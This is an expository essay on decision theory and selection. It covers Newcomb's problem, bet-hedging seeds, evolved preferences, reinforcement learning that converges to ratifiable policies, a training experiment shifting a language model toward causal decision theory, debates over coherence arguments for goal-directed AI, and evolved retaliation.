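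One test of the agent used Newcomb's problem with $1 in the clear box and either $10 or nothing in the closed one. If the agent takes only the closed box with probability p and the predictor's accuracy is α, the closed box is full with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. Raising p from 0 to 1 therefore gains $10(2α − 1) on average from the closed box and loses $1 from the clear one, so one-boxing is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose the best policy at every accuracy tested.

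This result provides little evidence about worst-case reasoning, because the designers gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn. Any agent that compared whole policies would have done the same, and Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that EDT also takes one box.

Their other experiments test Knightian uncertainty directly. An agent repeatedly chooses between two arms, one of which gives a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, choosing the better arm also risks a loss of 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior gave them a 1% probability had a catastrophe rate of 65%, compared with 4% for the infra-Bayesian agent. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian one. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution lost it reward. Its median regret, the reward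 it lost relative to the best policy for the true world, was 39.6, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior.

An infra-Bayesian designer still has to decide which uncertainties to assign probabilities to, and in the 100-round mugging this decision determines the policy. If she assigns each coin a probability of 1/2 of landing heads, the agent pays, as an updateless agent would. If she assigns no probabilities to the coins, the agent refuses, because the worst case is a loss of $10,000 for paying and $0 for refusing. Refusing protects the agent from a predictor who owns only two-tailed coins, but it gives up $495,000 in expectation if he picks his coins fairly.

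## What natural selection and training favour

Someone who builds an infra-Bayesian agent decides in advance how it will treat uncertainty, but nobody decides this for plants and animals. They inherit policies from their parents, with occasional changes, and policies that leave more descendants become more common. Natural selection therefore favours policies for their results across a whole lineage, over many generations and kinds of weather. The policy it favours most can include acts that look like mistakes for the organism that performs them.

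### Seeds that wait for a better year

Suppose an annual plant lives in a desert where wet and dry years are equally likely and nothing predicts which is coming. A seed that germinates leaves 4 descendants in a wet year and none in a dry one. A seed that stays dormant survives to the next year, so it counts as 1 descendant either way. Germinating leaves 2 descendants on average and staying dormant leaves 1, so a seed that maximized its expected number of descendants would germinate. But a lineage whose seeds always germinate dies out in the first dry year.

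Suppose instead that each seed germinates with probability g. In a large lineage, a share g of the seeds germinates every year. The lineage then multiplies by 4g + (1 − g) = 1 + 3g in a wet year and by 1 − g in a dry one. Since about half of all years are wet in the long run, its growth depends on the product of these two factors:

(1 + 3g)(1 − g) = 1 + 2g − 3g²

This is largest when g is 1/3.

| Share that germinates | Factor in a wet year | Factor in a dry year | Average of the two | Long-run factor per year |
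|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 | 1.33 | 1.15 |
| 1/2 | 2.5 | 1/2 | 1.5 | 1.12 |
| 2/3 | 3 | 1/3 | 1.67 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

After ten years, a lineage whose seeds always germinate has an average of 1,024 descendants per original seed, but only because it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of about a million. Otherwise it has none. A lineage in which a third of the seeds germinate each year has about 4.2 descendants per original seed after five wet years and five dry ones. Biologists call such a policy *bet-hedging*, because it gives up some average success to reduce the variation between years.

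The seed's problem has the same structure as the absent-minded driver's. A seed that meets a dry year followed by a wet one leaves no descendants if it germinates at once, 4 if it waits a year, and 1 if it waits twice. If p is the probability of staying dormant, the product above becomes 4p − 3p², which is also the value of the driver's policy. The seed cannot detect which year it is in, so its best policy is to wait with probability 2/3, just as the driver's is to drive on with probability 2/3.

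If seeds can detect a cue about whether the year will be wet, the best share to germinate depends on that cue. When the probability of a wet year given the cue is q, long-run growth is highest if a share (4q − 1)/3 of the seeds germinates, or none if q is below 1/4. With a cue that is right 80% of the time, 73% should germinate after a promising cue and none after a bad one. The lineage then grows by about 40% a year, compared with 15% without the cue. The logarithm of long-run growth is a sum with a separate term for each cue, so the best overall policy is also the best one after each cue. Selection can therefore favour plants that respond to evidence as if they conditionalized on it, although a seed has no credences. Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, prove a similar result: a type that can observe which of two environments it is in and match its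 choice to it outgrows any type that makes the same choice in both.

### Private and shared risks

Selection favours bet-hedging because all the seeds share the same weather. If each seed had an independent chance of a good spot, about half the seeds in a large lineage would succeed every year. A lineage that always germinated would then double annually and outgrow the others.

The economist Arthur Robson analysed this difference in 1996. When risks are independent across individuals, a large population grows at the average rate, so selection favours whatever maximizes expected offspring. This leads to expected utility theory for the things that help an organism reproduce, such as food. If f(r) is the expected number of offspring from an amount of food r, selection favours the gamble with the highest expected f(r), so f acts as a utility function. Suppose 1, 4 and 9 units of food lead to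 1, 2 and 3 offspring. An organism that is risk-neutral about offspring should then be indifferent between 4 units for certain and an even chance of 1 or 9, which makes it risk-averse about food, since the gamble averages 5 units.

Shared risks are worse for a population's long-run growth than independent risks with the same odds. Suppose each individual has an even chance of 1.5 or 0.6 offspring. If the risks are independent, the population grows by 5% a generation. If one coin toss each generation settles the outcome for everyone, the long-run growth factor is √(1.5 × 0.6), or about 0.95, and the population shrinks towards extinction. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, so an agent who considered only her own odds would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

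Selection may therefore favour *interdependent* preferences, in which the value of an outcome depends on how others fare. Robson and Robalino describe a model by Curry in which the most successful type maximizes its own offspring divided by the average offspring of the rest of the population. The seeds illustrate how this works. When one third of a large lineage germinates, it multiplies by 2 in a wet year and by 2/3 in a dry one. The expected relative success of a single seed is then

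- germinating: 0.5 × 4/2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1
- staying dormant: 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1/(2/3) = 1

A seed that maximized relative success would be indifferent between germinating and staying dormant, as the driver is indifferent at the exit under his best policy. If half the seeds germinated, dormancy would be worth 1.2 and germinating 0.8, so too many would be germinating. Preferences for relative success still fit expected utility theory if outcomes include what happens to everyone else, but they violate the narrower assumption, common in economics, that people care only about their own payoffs.

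The penalty for shared risk depends on how a population reproduces. Robatto and Szentes showed in 2013 that it disappears if organisms reproduce continuously and their birth and death rates do not vary with age. A population that grows at rate r₁ half the time and r₂ the other half grows at (r₁ + r₂)/2 in the long run, so a shared gamble over growth rates is as good as growing at the average rate for certain. Robson and Samuelson replied in 2019 that shared and independent risk generally differ again when fertility or mortality varies with age, though in some cases shared risk is better. If organisms reproduce only at one age, the results are essentially those of the yearly model.

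An experiment by Oprea and Robalino, which Robson and Robalino review, tested whether people dislike shared risk. Each subject chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50, and was paid for each box unless a laser fired at a random height hit the stack. A risk-neutral person would stack 25, and subjects playing alone averaged 19.5. They stacked fewer when their choice also set the height of 30 other people's stacks and the same laser threatened them all. Subjects also became more cautious when they chose only for themselves but shared the laser, so reluctance to gamble with other people's money does not seem to be the full explanation. When the experimenters hung a subject's stack from the ceiling, so that her payoffs tended to rise when the others' fell, the extra caution disappeared.

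The effect is small, about the size of the difference in risk aversion between men and women. Thirty-one people in a laboratory are far too few for shared risk to affect a population's growth, but Robson and Robalino suggest that people have a general dislike of shared risk that persists in small groups. The experiment supports this explanation over simple selfishness, but it cannot show that natural selection produced the dislike.

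### Inherited preferences and learned beliefs

If selection acts on whole policies, it could in principle fix every act in advance, as it roughly does for seeds. Robson and Robalino explain why many animals instead have something like a utility function. Local conditions, such as where food is this week, change too fast for selection to build in a response, but an individual can observe them. The long-run effects of a balanced diet are hard for an individual to observe but stay much the same for many generations. An animal therefore does best if it inherits its preferences and learns the probabilities.

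An inherited preference can give an animal an advantage over one that learns only from experience. Suppose option A leads to 2 offspring with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, while option B has these probabilities reversed. An animal with no initial preference tries each option once and keeps the one that did better, tossing a coin after a tie. It settles on A only two thirds of the time, so it averages 1.56 offspring from the option it keeps. An animal born preferring A averages 1.67. If the two types start out equally numerous, the second will be about 30 times as numerous as the first after fifty generations.

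### Evolved choices that look intransitive

Inherited rules can also produce choices that seem circular. The biologists Alasdair Houston, John McNamara and Mark Steer showed in 2007 that maximizing fitness can lead to intransitive choices. In 2014 McNamara, Pete Trimmer and Houston showed that an animal maximizing its rate of food gain can also make such choices, because the food in front of it may indicate what will be available soon.

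Suppose an animal meets pairs of foods and can eat only one from each pair. While it eats, it can't look for other food. A minute of looking gains it 1 unit of energy in poor surroundings and 2 in rich ones.

| Food | Energy | Minutes to eat | Net value in poor surroundings | Net value in rich surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Fruit | 8 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Berry | 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

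Suppose also that nuts and berries appear together only in rich surroundings, while the other two pairs appear only in poor ones. The animal should then take the nut over the fruit, the fruit over the berry, and the berry over the nut. These choices look cyclic to an observer who records only the foods, but each one brings in the most energy.

The cycle disappears if we treat a nut in poor surroundings and a nut in rich surroundings as different options, just as the conflict in the traveller's preferences disappeared when we distinguished cities by where she came from. The animal is safe from money pumps in its own habitat, because nobody there offers to swap foods for a fee. But it would lose energy in a laboratory where an experimenter presented the pairs at random, because each pair would lead it to expect the wrong surroundings.

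In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues distinguish three standards of rationality. Economists call choices rational when they are consistent, biologists when they promote fitness, and philosophers and psychologists when they result from appropriate reasoning. The foraging animal meets the biological standard but seems to fail the economic one, though it fails only when its options are described coarsely. Models of this kind therefore show that an observer can easily mistake a good policy for an incoherent one, but not that selection favours cyclic preferences among fully described outcomes.

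### What selection theorems derive

John Wentworth (johnswentworth) proposed the research programme on selection theorems. Each theorem assumes a selection pressure and a class of environments, and derives a property of the resulting agents. The pressure can be a mechanism, such as natural selection or neural network training, or just a criterion, such as never making a set of bets that is sure to lose. Some existing results fit this pattern.

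| Result | What selection rewards | Environments | Property derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet-hedging in seeds | long-run growth | wet and dry years that all seeds share | one third of seeds germinate |
| Kelly criterion for gamblers | long-run growth of wealth | repeated bets with reinvested winnings | bets maximize the expected logarithm of wealth |
| Dutch book theorem | no sure losses | every finite set of bets | credences obey the probability axioms |

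A theorem is easier to prove for a class of environments in which agents meet every situation that could expose a fault, but it then applies to fewer real agents. For example, an animal with incoherent credences loses nothing if the bets that make up a Dutch book against it never arise in its habitat. Wentworth thinks that hidden assumptions in current coherence theorems are the main reason people do not behave as the theorems imply.

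He most wants to derive an agent's *type signature*: what kinds of things its goals and its model of the world are, what they take as input, and how they connect. Existing theorems are mostly about behaviour instead, because they assume that selection depends only on results. If a third of each plant's seeds germinate, two plants multiply equally fast, whether the cause is variation in the seed coat or a chemical process inside the seed. Likewise, the three walkers who carry umbrellas according to the forecast stay equally dry, if calculation takes no time or effort.

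Deriving structure requires some further fact about how selection finds and keeps designs. For example, calculation may use energy, so that selection eliminates designs that waste it. Wentworth argues that selection more easily finds and keeps designs that still work after small changes, and suggests that these designs may tend to be modular. From facts like these, we could probably prove only that most selected agents have the structure, because selection may always find, by chance, an untidy design that works just as well.

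A later result comes closer to describing an agent's internal structure. According to Bhui and colleagues, any agent that adapts well to change must have learned an approximate causal model of the world, at least implicitly. An implicit model might exist only in the pattern of the agent's responses to different changes, with no separate component that an engineer could find and inspect.

### Learning to take both boxes

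Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it receives, is also a kind of selection. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues asked which policies reinforcement learning can settle on when rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its acts. Linsefors later suggested that their result counts as a selection theorem.

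The motivating example is a self-driving car. Suppose the car drives either carefully or aggressively each day, chosen at random, and other drivers don't know which. Careful driving may do better in this test because it prevents accidents. But once people know that a type of car always drives carefully, they may cut it off and refuse to give way. The value of driving carefully on one occasion therefore depends on how often the car does so.

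Bell and colleagues study *value-based* algorithms. Such an algorithm keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward from each act a, usually picks the act with the highest estimate, and sometimes tries another. For a single repeated decision, after receiving reward r it sets

Q(a) ← (1 − α)Q(a) + αr

where α, the learning rate, determines how much the latest reward counts.

In one version of Newcomb's problem, the closed box contains 10 with probability p, where p is the agent's own probability of taking only that box, and the clear box always contains 5. One-boxing earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Because two-boxing earns 5 more whatever the current policy, an agent that learns from estimates of each act's reward shifts towards taking both boxes. As it does so, p falls and both acts become less rewarding. The agent ends up earning 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

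A policy is *ratifiable* if every act it sometimes chooses has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. Formally, if q_π(a | s) is the expected reward from act a in situation s under policy π, then

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max over b of q_π(b | s)

In the Newcomb example, only two-boxing is ratifiable. The condition resembles the test for whether causal decision theory accepts a policy.

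Bell and colleagues prove that if a value-based learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable in every situation the learner keeps meeting. They assume that the learner eventually almost always picks the acts with the highest estimated values, and that these estimates become accurate if its policy settles. So if the final policy included an inferior act, the learner would eventually estimate that act's value as lower than an alternative's and move away from it.

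A learner estimates every act accurately only if it keeps trying all of them. If it stops trying two-boxing early, it may never discover the extra 5 and can go on one-boxing. Bell and colleagues therefore prove only that, for learners that stop exploring, the acts they still choose must be equally good. Every policy that always chooses the same act meets this condition, so a learner can end up one-boxing, the best policy in Newcomb's problem, because it failed to explore.

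### Learning that never settles

A ratifiable policy always exists if rewards change continuously with the agent's policy, but a learner may never reach it. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death has predicted which city the agent will be in, and the agent survives only by going to the other one. Bell and colleagues give survival a reward of 10. If the agent stays in Damascus with probability d, staying earns 10(1 − d) on average and fleeing to Aleppo earns 10d. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also the best policy.

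A learner that goes to its favourite city 90% of the time cannot settle on any policy. While it favours Damascus, going there earns 1 on average and going to Aleppo earns 9, so its estimates eventually favour Aleppo. It then goes to Aleppo 90% of the time, and the rewards reverse. Exploring less widens the gap between the rewards. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability, which this learner cannot do because it always strongly favours one.

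Learners that gradually make their choices less random do better in some problems. In an uneven version of Death in Damascus, where the best policy is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time, Bell and colleagues found that such learners reliably reached this policy if the randomness fell slowly enough. But they also constructed a problem with three acts in which these learners almost surely never settle on a policy. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who copies the agent's probabilities, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good, their simulated agents kept changing which act they favoured. Bell and colleagues conjecture that for some of these agents, the long-run frequency of each act never stabilises.

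### Optimizing the policy directly

An algorithm that assigns values to whole policies can avoid the two-boxing trap. In the Newcomb example, a policy of one-boxing with probability p has an expected reward of

V(p) = p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest when p is 1. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work on learners that value policies in this way, which usually converge on the best policy among those they consider. The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem also ranks complete policies, so the theorem about value-based learners does not apply to it.

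Adjusting a policy directly is not enough by itself. *Policy-gradient* methods, which Bell and colleagues left for later work, change the probabilities of acts in whichever direction seems to raise reward. The true effect of a small increase in p has two parts:

- It replaces some two-boxing with one-boxing, which changes the reward at a rate of 10p − (10p + 5) = −5.
- It makes the closed box more likely to be full whichever act the agent takes, which changes the reward at a rate of +10.

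Together they give +5, which matches the formula for V. The usual policy-gradient estimate compares the rewards of different acts under the current policy, so it captures only the −5 and moves the agent towards two-boxing, much as value-based learning does.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) studies the same difficulty for a learner whose policy changes the rewards and behaviour of its environment. The obvious remedy is to deploy a policy, retrain for the environment that results, and repeat. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, this converges to a *performatively stable* policy, which is optimal for the environment it brings about. For a single decision where only reward counts, a stable policy is the same as a ratifiable one. Retraining in the Newcomb example therefore leads to two-boxing, which is optimal whenever we hold the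 contents of the closed box fixed.

Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the best policy instead of a stable one. Their algorithm estimates the whole gradient by deploying slightly different policies, letting the environment respond to each, and comparing the total rewards. In the Newcomb example, one-boxing with probability 0.5 earns 7.5 and with probability 0.6 earns 8, so the comparison favours one-boxing. They prove that the algorithm reaches a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable number of steps.

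The guarantee requires the environment to respond smoothly to the policy and the learner to visit every situation often enough. The algorithm optimizes reward plus a bonus for random behaviour, and this bonus must be large compared with the environment's sensitivity to the policy. The resulting policy may therefore randomize more than the one that is best for reward alone. Testing policies by deploying them can also be slow. A car company, for example, would have to put each driving style on the road long enough for other drivers to learn about it.

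Training a language model can also favour the causal answer. In *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* (2026), Kimi K2.6 played prisoner's dilemmas that it was told were against copies of itself. Each copy scored 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected, while a lone defector gained 2 and the other player lost 1. The experimenters sampled 16 responses at a time, scored each against the others, and reinforced those that beat the group's average. If eight responses cooperate and eight defect, the cooperators average about −0.07 points and the defectors about 1.07. Training therefore favours defection, even though every response would score 1 if all cooperated and 0 if all defected.

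The change extended to abstract questions. After training, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory. On a set of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 changed the other way. The experimenters chose a simple set-up to make the effect easy to observe, and they do not know how strong it would be in ordinary training. The result shows that a training method can shape a model's stated decision theory without anyone intending it.

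Without such training, language models tend to give the answers that functional decision theory recommends. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* (2026) reports informal tests of leading models of early 2026 on Newcomb's problem, the smoking lesion and Sleeping Beauty. The models took one box, chose to smoke and gave 1/3 as Beauty's credence in heads. In the Kimi experiment, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in all 100 samples. However, the models were presumably trained on many discussions of these famous puzzles, so their answers may reflect what people have written more than how the models would choose when a prediction affected their own rewards.

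## Whether reason or selection better explains the form of agents

Kimi came to favour causal decision theory because training rewarded defection, without needing an argument for it. A philosopher can arrive at the same theory by reading about Newcomb's problem and being convinced by the case for taking both boxes. Selection seems to explain Kimi's view and reason the philosopher's, but the philosopher's ability to follow arguments also evolved, so it is unclear whether reason explains anything that selection doesn't.

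### The argument for explanation by reason

The case for giving reason a separate place has three premises:

1. Some truths about which inferences and choices are sound hold in every environment, as the truths of arithmetic do.
2. Sufficiently capable agents can work out some of these truths.
3. Agents that have worked them out change how they form beliefs and make choices in order to comply.

If all three are true, some features of capable agents exist partly because certain ways of reasoning are sound, not only because selection favoured them.

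The second premise does not require mysterious access to abstract truths. Pebbles obey arithmetic, so an agent can learn to add by handling them. It can then prove that there is no largest prime number, which it could not learn from any pile of pebbles. Similarly, someone who has never met Parfit's driver can work out that he would leave her in the desert if she were the kind of person who refuses to pay. This gives her an argument for becoming someone who pays. Such reasoning takes time and effort, so even a capable agent will usually rely on habit.

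The first premise is more secure for beliefs than for choices. The theorems about conditionalization hold everywhere, given their assumptions. The arguments for complete preferences need the further assumption that only what lies ahead should affect a choice, which Gustafsson accepts and Thornley rejects. So to explain why an agent has complete preferences, we would also have to explain why it accepted that assumption.

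The third premise is the weakest, because people often accept a norm and continue to break it.

A natural objection is that selection explains the form of agents without any appeal to soundness. An animal that responds well to evidence finds more food and leaves more descendants, so unrelated species evolve similar computations. Defenders of explanation by reason reply that every possible computation exists in the abstract before anything performs it. On their view, selection determines which computations organisms perform, and therefore which truths of reason matter to them.

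The reply does not establish enough. Unsound computations also exist in the abstract, such as a rule that lowers the credence in rain after every forecast of rain. Abstract existence therefore can't explain why animals use better rules. Soundness can help explain why those rules are *useful*, and so why selection favours them. But the argument's conclusion was also about agents that change because they have understood something, and the reply does not show that any agent changes in this way.

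### What mathematics explains about a honeycomb

The dispute runs together three questions that can have different answers:

- Why is a feature advantageous?
- How did it arise in a particular agent?
- Why do different processes arrive at it?

Honeycombs show the difference. Thomas Hales proved in 1999 that a grid of regular hexagons divides a plane into equal areas using the least total length of wall. Square cells of the same area need about 7% more wall, and triangular cells about 22% more. If wax is hard for bees to produce, the theorem explains why hexagons are advantageous.

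The honeycomb theorem shows that a hexagonal grid divides a plane into equal areas with the least total wall length, but it does not explain how bees came to build hexagonal cells. Selection may have favoured bees that wasted less wax. Some researchers also think that bees build roughly round cells, which the warm wax then pulls into hexagons. Soap bubbles squeezed between two sheets of glass form hexagons too, without any selection. Surface tension shortens the bubbles' walls, and selection for saving wax would favour shorter walls in a comb, so the theorem helps explain why such different processes produce the same shape.

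The philosopher Marc Lange argued in 2013 that the usual explanation of why honeycombs are hexagonal is causal, because it describes the selection pressures on bees. He calls an explanation "distinctively mathematical" only if it explains a fact that no change in causes could have altered. His simplest example is a mother's failure to divide 23 whole strawberries evenly among three children. The corresponding fact about bees is that no way of dividing a comb into equal cells would have used less wax than hexagons.

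Another philosopher, Alan Baker, had earlier used periodical cicadas to argue that mathematics is essential to some biological explanations. These insects emerge every 13 or 17 years, both prime numbers. A cicada with a 16-year cycle could meet a predator with a 4-year cycle every time it emerged, while one with a 17-year cycle would meet it only every fourth time. Number theory explains why prime cycles make such meetings less frequent. Biologists would have to determine whether avoiding predators actually produced the cicadas' cycles.

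Lange's distinction also applies to rules of belief. Mathematics alone explains why, under the conditions that Greaves and Wallace set out, no updating rule has higher expected accuracy than conditionalizing. Explaining why a particular animal behaves as if it conditionalized also requires its history. Mathematics can rule out an agent's existence only if the agent's description is impossible to satisfy. The accuracy argument, for example, shows what is wrong with incoherent credences, but agents can still have them.

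A useful theory of constraints should also predict how exceptions arise. Biologists have calculated that ribosomes, which make proteins, take up a growing share of the cell as bacteria get larger, until at a volume of about 10⁻¹⁵ cubic metres a typical bacterium would have to consist entirely of ribosomes. Some giant bacteria exceed this limit because storage compartments fill about 98% of their volume, so they need far less protein than a typical cell of that size. Similarly, Thornley's agent with incomplete preferences escapes a money pump by remembering what it has turned down. The usual argument depends on the agent being unable to use such memories, just as the usual size limit depends on the cell not being mostly storage.

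### Fitness and utility

Biologists often describe organisms as if they were trying to maximize fitness, and economists describe people as if they were trying to maximize utility. The philosopher Samir Okasha compares the two in *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) and argues that treating an organism as an agent makes sense only if its traits contribute to a single overall goal. A gene that spreads at the expense of the rest of the organism breaks this unity, somewhat as a veto can prevent a committee from acting like one agent.

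Fitness also differs from utility in that biologists can count an animal's offspring without knowing what the animal prefers, whereas decision theorists derive utilities from preferences. Coherence does not guarantee fitness, since a couple who prefer travel to children can be coherent and leave no descendants. The foraging animal whose choices look circular may still leave many, so fitness does not guarantee coherence as an observer would measure it.

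The philosopher Sterelny, in *From fitness to utility*, similarly compares models of human behaviour in which people maximize fitness with models in which they maximize utility. The two kinds of model use much the same mathematics but differ in the mechanisms that fit people's actions to their ends. Sterelny suggests that we need both because human agency has changed. Foragers plan over hours or days, subsistence farmers over months, and people who pay into pensions over decades.

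Much of that change happened within the last 10,000 years, and no ancestral population faced selection for saving into a pension, so learning, institutions and argument probably explain a good deal of it. This is still weak evidence that individuals reason as decision theory describes. Defenders of the economists' model claim that people develop good habits for important, frequent decisions, even if their minds are a jumble of shortcuts. As Sterelny notes, they do not take the model to describe how the mind computes.

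### Whether coherence arguments exert a force

Some writers on AI expect capable machines to become coherent because incoherence is wasteful, and so to pursue goals forcefully. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, denied that coherence arguments support this conclusion. For any agent, we can invent a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the agent does in each situation and 0 to anything else. A robot that twitches on the floor maximizes such a function. Expected utility theory alone therefore does not imply that an agent will pursue anything we would recognize as a goal.

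Grace (2021) replies in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can make some behaviour more likely without making any behaviour impossible. She adds that coherence depends on what an agent actually believes and wants, so an agent is not coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function that makes it look coherent.

In her example, an assistant program agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week and can't attend the classes. An observer could suppose that the program enjoys accepting offers. But if it wants a good membership and low spending, and has weighted these aims differently at each step, it has a reason to change its policy.

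Grace describes three routes by which such reasons could affect real agents. An agent may reform its own preferences, the process that produces agents may make them more coherent, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Only the first requires an agent to respond to a reason. The third is selection, and the second may be either selection or the work of a designer who has followed the argument. Even if Grace is right about the force, much of it may come from selection.

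She also admits its strength is unknown. People do notice conflicts among their preferences and try to resolve them, but after hundreds of thousands of years they still make the choices Allais described. She leaves open whether a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

In the discussion of Grace's essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that nobody has explained what an agent's internal preferences are, independently of its behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of a video game character. Real people do die after enough damage, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver by maximizing its health points would learn little about livers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that it would still be a great advance to prove that doctors should assign health points when deciding whom to treat first. Both can be right, because a quantity can be useful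 for comparing choices without corresponding to any part of the agent.

Shah replied that he had been arguing only against a different claim, that intelligence by itself implies caring about anything. He accepted that coherence arguments can explain why an agent that already cares about fairly simple things would pursue them more consistently. He and Grace largely agreed that an agent with weak or conflicting goals may face pressure towards stronger ones, while an agent with no goals probably faces none. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise concludes that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls Shah's argument technically sound but maintains that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour.

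Defenders of coherence arguments have since argued that a training process that scores a program by later outcomes will penalize it for trading in circles, even if the trades could be justified by some utility function. Their critics answer that the concern for outcomes then comes from the scoring. This seems right, and it makes selection the explanation. Training stops the program from trading in circles because such trades score badly, for the reason given by the theorem about circular preferences.

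Other critics doubt that becoming more capable makes an agent more coherent. Resolving internal conflicts takes self-knowledge, while most capabilities depend on knowledge of the world. An agent with limited computation must divide its effort between the two kinds of knowledge. A complicated task may also require an agent to act coherently during the task without requiring it to have the same aims at all other times.

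### Evolved retaliation

Retaliation is a good test because natural selection can favour an act that an updating agent would refuse to perform. Suppose a theft costs the victim 10, and retaliating costs her another 5 without recovering anything. Thieves recognize and avoid a retaliator with probability q, and otherwise rob her. They always rob people who do not retaliate. In each meeting with a thief, a retaliator loses 15(1 − q) on average and a non-retaliator loses 10. The retaliator does better when

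15(1 − q) < 10, or q > 1/3

The table also includes a *bluffer*, who looks like a retaliator to thieves but never retaliates.

| Chance that thieves avoid her (q) | Non-retaliator's loss | Retaliator's average loss | Bluffer's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| 1/3 | 10 | 10 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 7.5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 3 | 2 |

If q is 0.5, a retaliator who meets 100 thieves can expect about 50 thefts and a total loss of 750, while a non-retaliator loses 1,000. Every act of retaliation makes her worse off, so her advantage comes entirely from the meetings in which no theft occurs. If losses reduce the number of offspring proportionally and individuals face independent risks, selection favours retaliators.

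An updateless agent would reach the same conclusion by comparing the two policies before meeting a thief. An agent who follows CDT or EDT and cares only about her losses would not retaliate after a theft, because by then it is too late to deter the thief and retaliating would only add 5 to her losses.

This contrast requires that thieves do not learn from her past actions. If retaliating once would prevent a later theft, she would lose 5 to save 10, and CDT would recommend it. Thieves must recognize her by something else, such as her temperament, for the example to separate updateless choice from ordinary investment in a reputation.

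The economist Robert Frank proposed in 1988 that emotions can play this role. As Sterelny describes the theory, people came to depend on partners who chose only those who seemed trustworthy, and the best way to seem trustworthy was to be trustworthy. On this account, moral emotions evolved both to motivate cooperation and to signal it. Frank applied similar reasoning to anger, which can deter a thief who sees that his victim would retaliate without calculating whether revenge was worthwhile.

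The signal must be hard to fake. A bluffer does better than a retaliator by 5(1 − q), so if bluffing carries no penalty, bluffers will spread until thieves have little reason to avoid anyone who looks angry. An updateless agent would also bluff if she could look like a retaliator without being one. Even without bluffers, retaliators can be hard to recognize. Critics of reputation models, whom Sterelny discusses, point out that an observer can't easily tell whether someone who refuses to cooperate is cheating or punishing a cheat.

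The economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari showed in 1992 how selection could produce this behaviour without an updateless procedure. In their *indirect evolutionary approach*, individuals choose whatever best satisfies their preferences, while their material success determines which preferences spread. If a victim of theft values revenge at 8 and loses 5 by retaliating, her net utility from retaliating is 3, so she retaliates even after updating on the theft. Her taste for revenge spreads if thieves can detect it often enough.

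At least three designs retaliate: an updateless agent who dislikes losing 5, an updating agent who enjoys revenge, and an animal with a reflex. The second agent's enjoyment of revenge does not fully explain its retaliation, because, as Sterelny argues, a model that explains behaviour by a preference or norm needs an independent account of how that preference or norm arose. Güth and Yaari's method provides such an account by explaining the taste for revenge by its effect on material success.

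These designs can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose a thief wears a blindfold when he picks his victims, and everyone knows it. The updateless agent has no reason to retaliate, since her policy could not have deterred him. The agent who enjoys revenge still retaliates, and so does the animal if the theft triggers its reflex.

According to Sterelny, people often cooperate in experimental games designed to prevent them from gaining a reputation, and many also punish those who take advantage of others. The economists Herbert Gintis and Samuel Bowles attribute this to social preferences, while their opponents attribute it to habits that are prudent in everyday life but not in the laboratory. Neither explanation requires people to follow an updateless procedure. An updateless person would have a reason to punish a stranger she will never meet again if enough people made decisions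 the way she does for their shared policy to affect how strangers behave. The experiments as described do not show that anyone reasons this way.

The inequality q > 1/3 explains why retaliation can be advantageous, and selection better explains how angry retaliators arose. Reasoning can produce the same policy without selection for anger. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling analysed how a threat can succeed even if carrying it out would hurt the person who made it. A government that adopts deterrence after studying his argument can state its reason for doing so, and can abandon deterrence if it learns that its enemies can't detect the policy.

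### Evidence that would separate the accounts

Reason better explains a feature shared by unrelated agents if they faced different pressures. Plants that respond to cues about the weather, foraging animals and statisticians all do something close to conditionalizing, but each benefits from using information well, so selection and learning may have favored much the same thing in all three. Agents differ more in how they choose. Reinforcement learners, for example, can end up taking one box or both in Newcomb's problem, depending partly on whether they estimate the value of whole policies or single acts.

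A stronger test would use an environment that rewards mistakes. Suppose rivals back down from anyone who overestimates her own strength, because they can't tell that her confidence is false. Selection would then favour overconfidence. If capable members of the species nevertheless worked out their true chances and adopted accurate beliefs, even though this made them less successful, selection for confidence could not explain the change.

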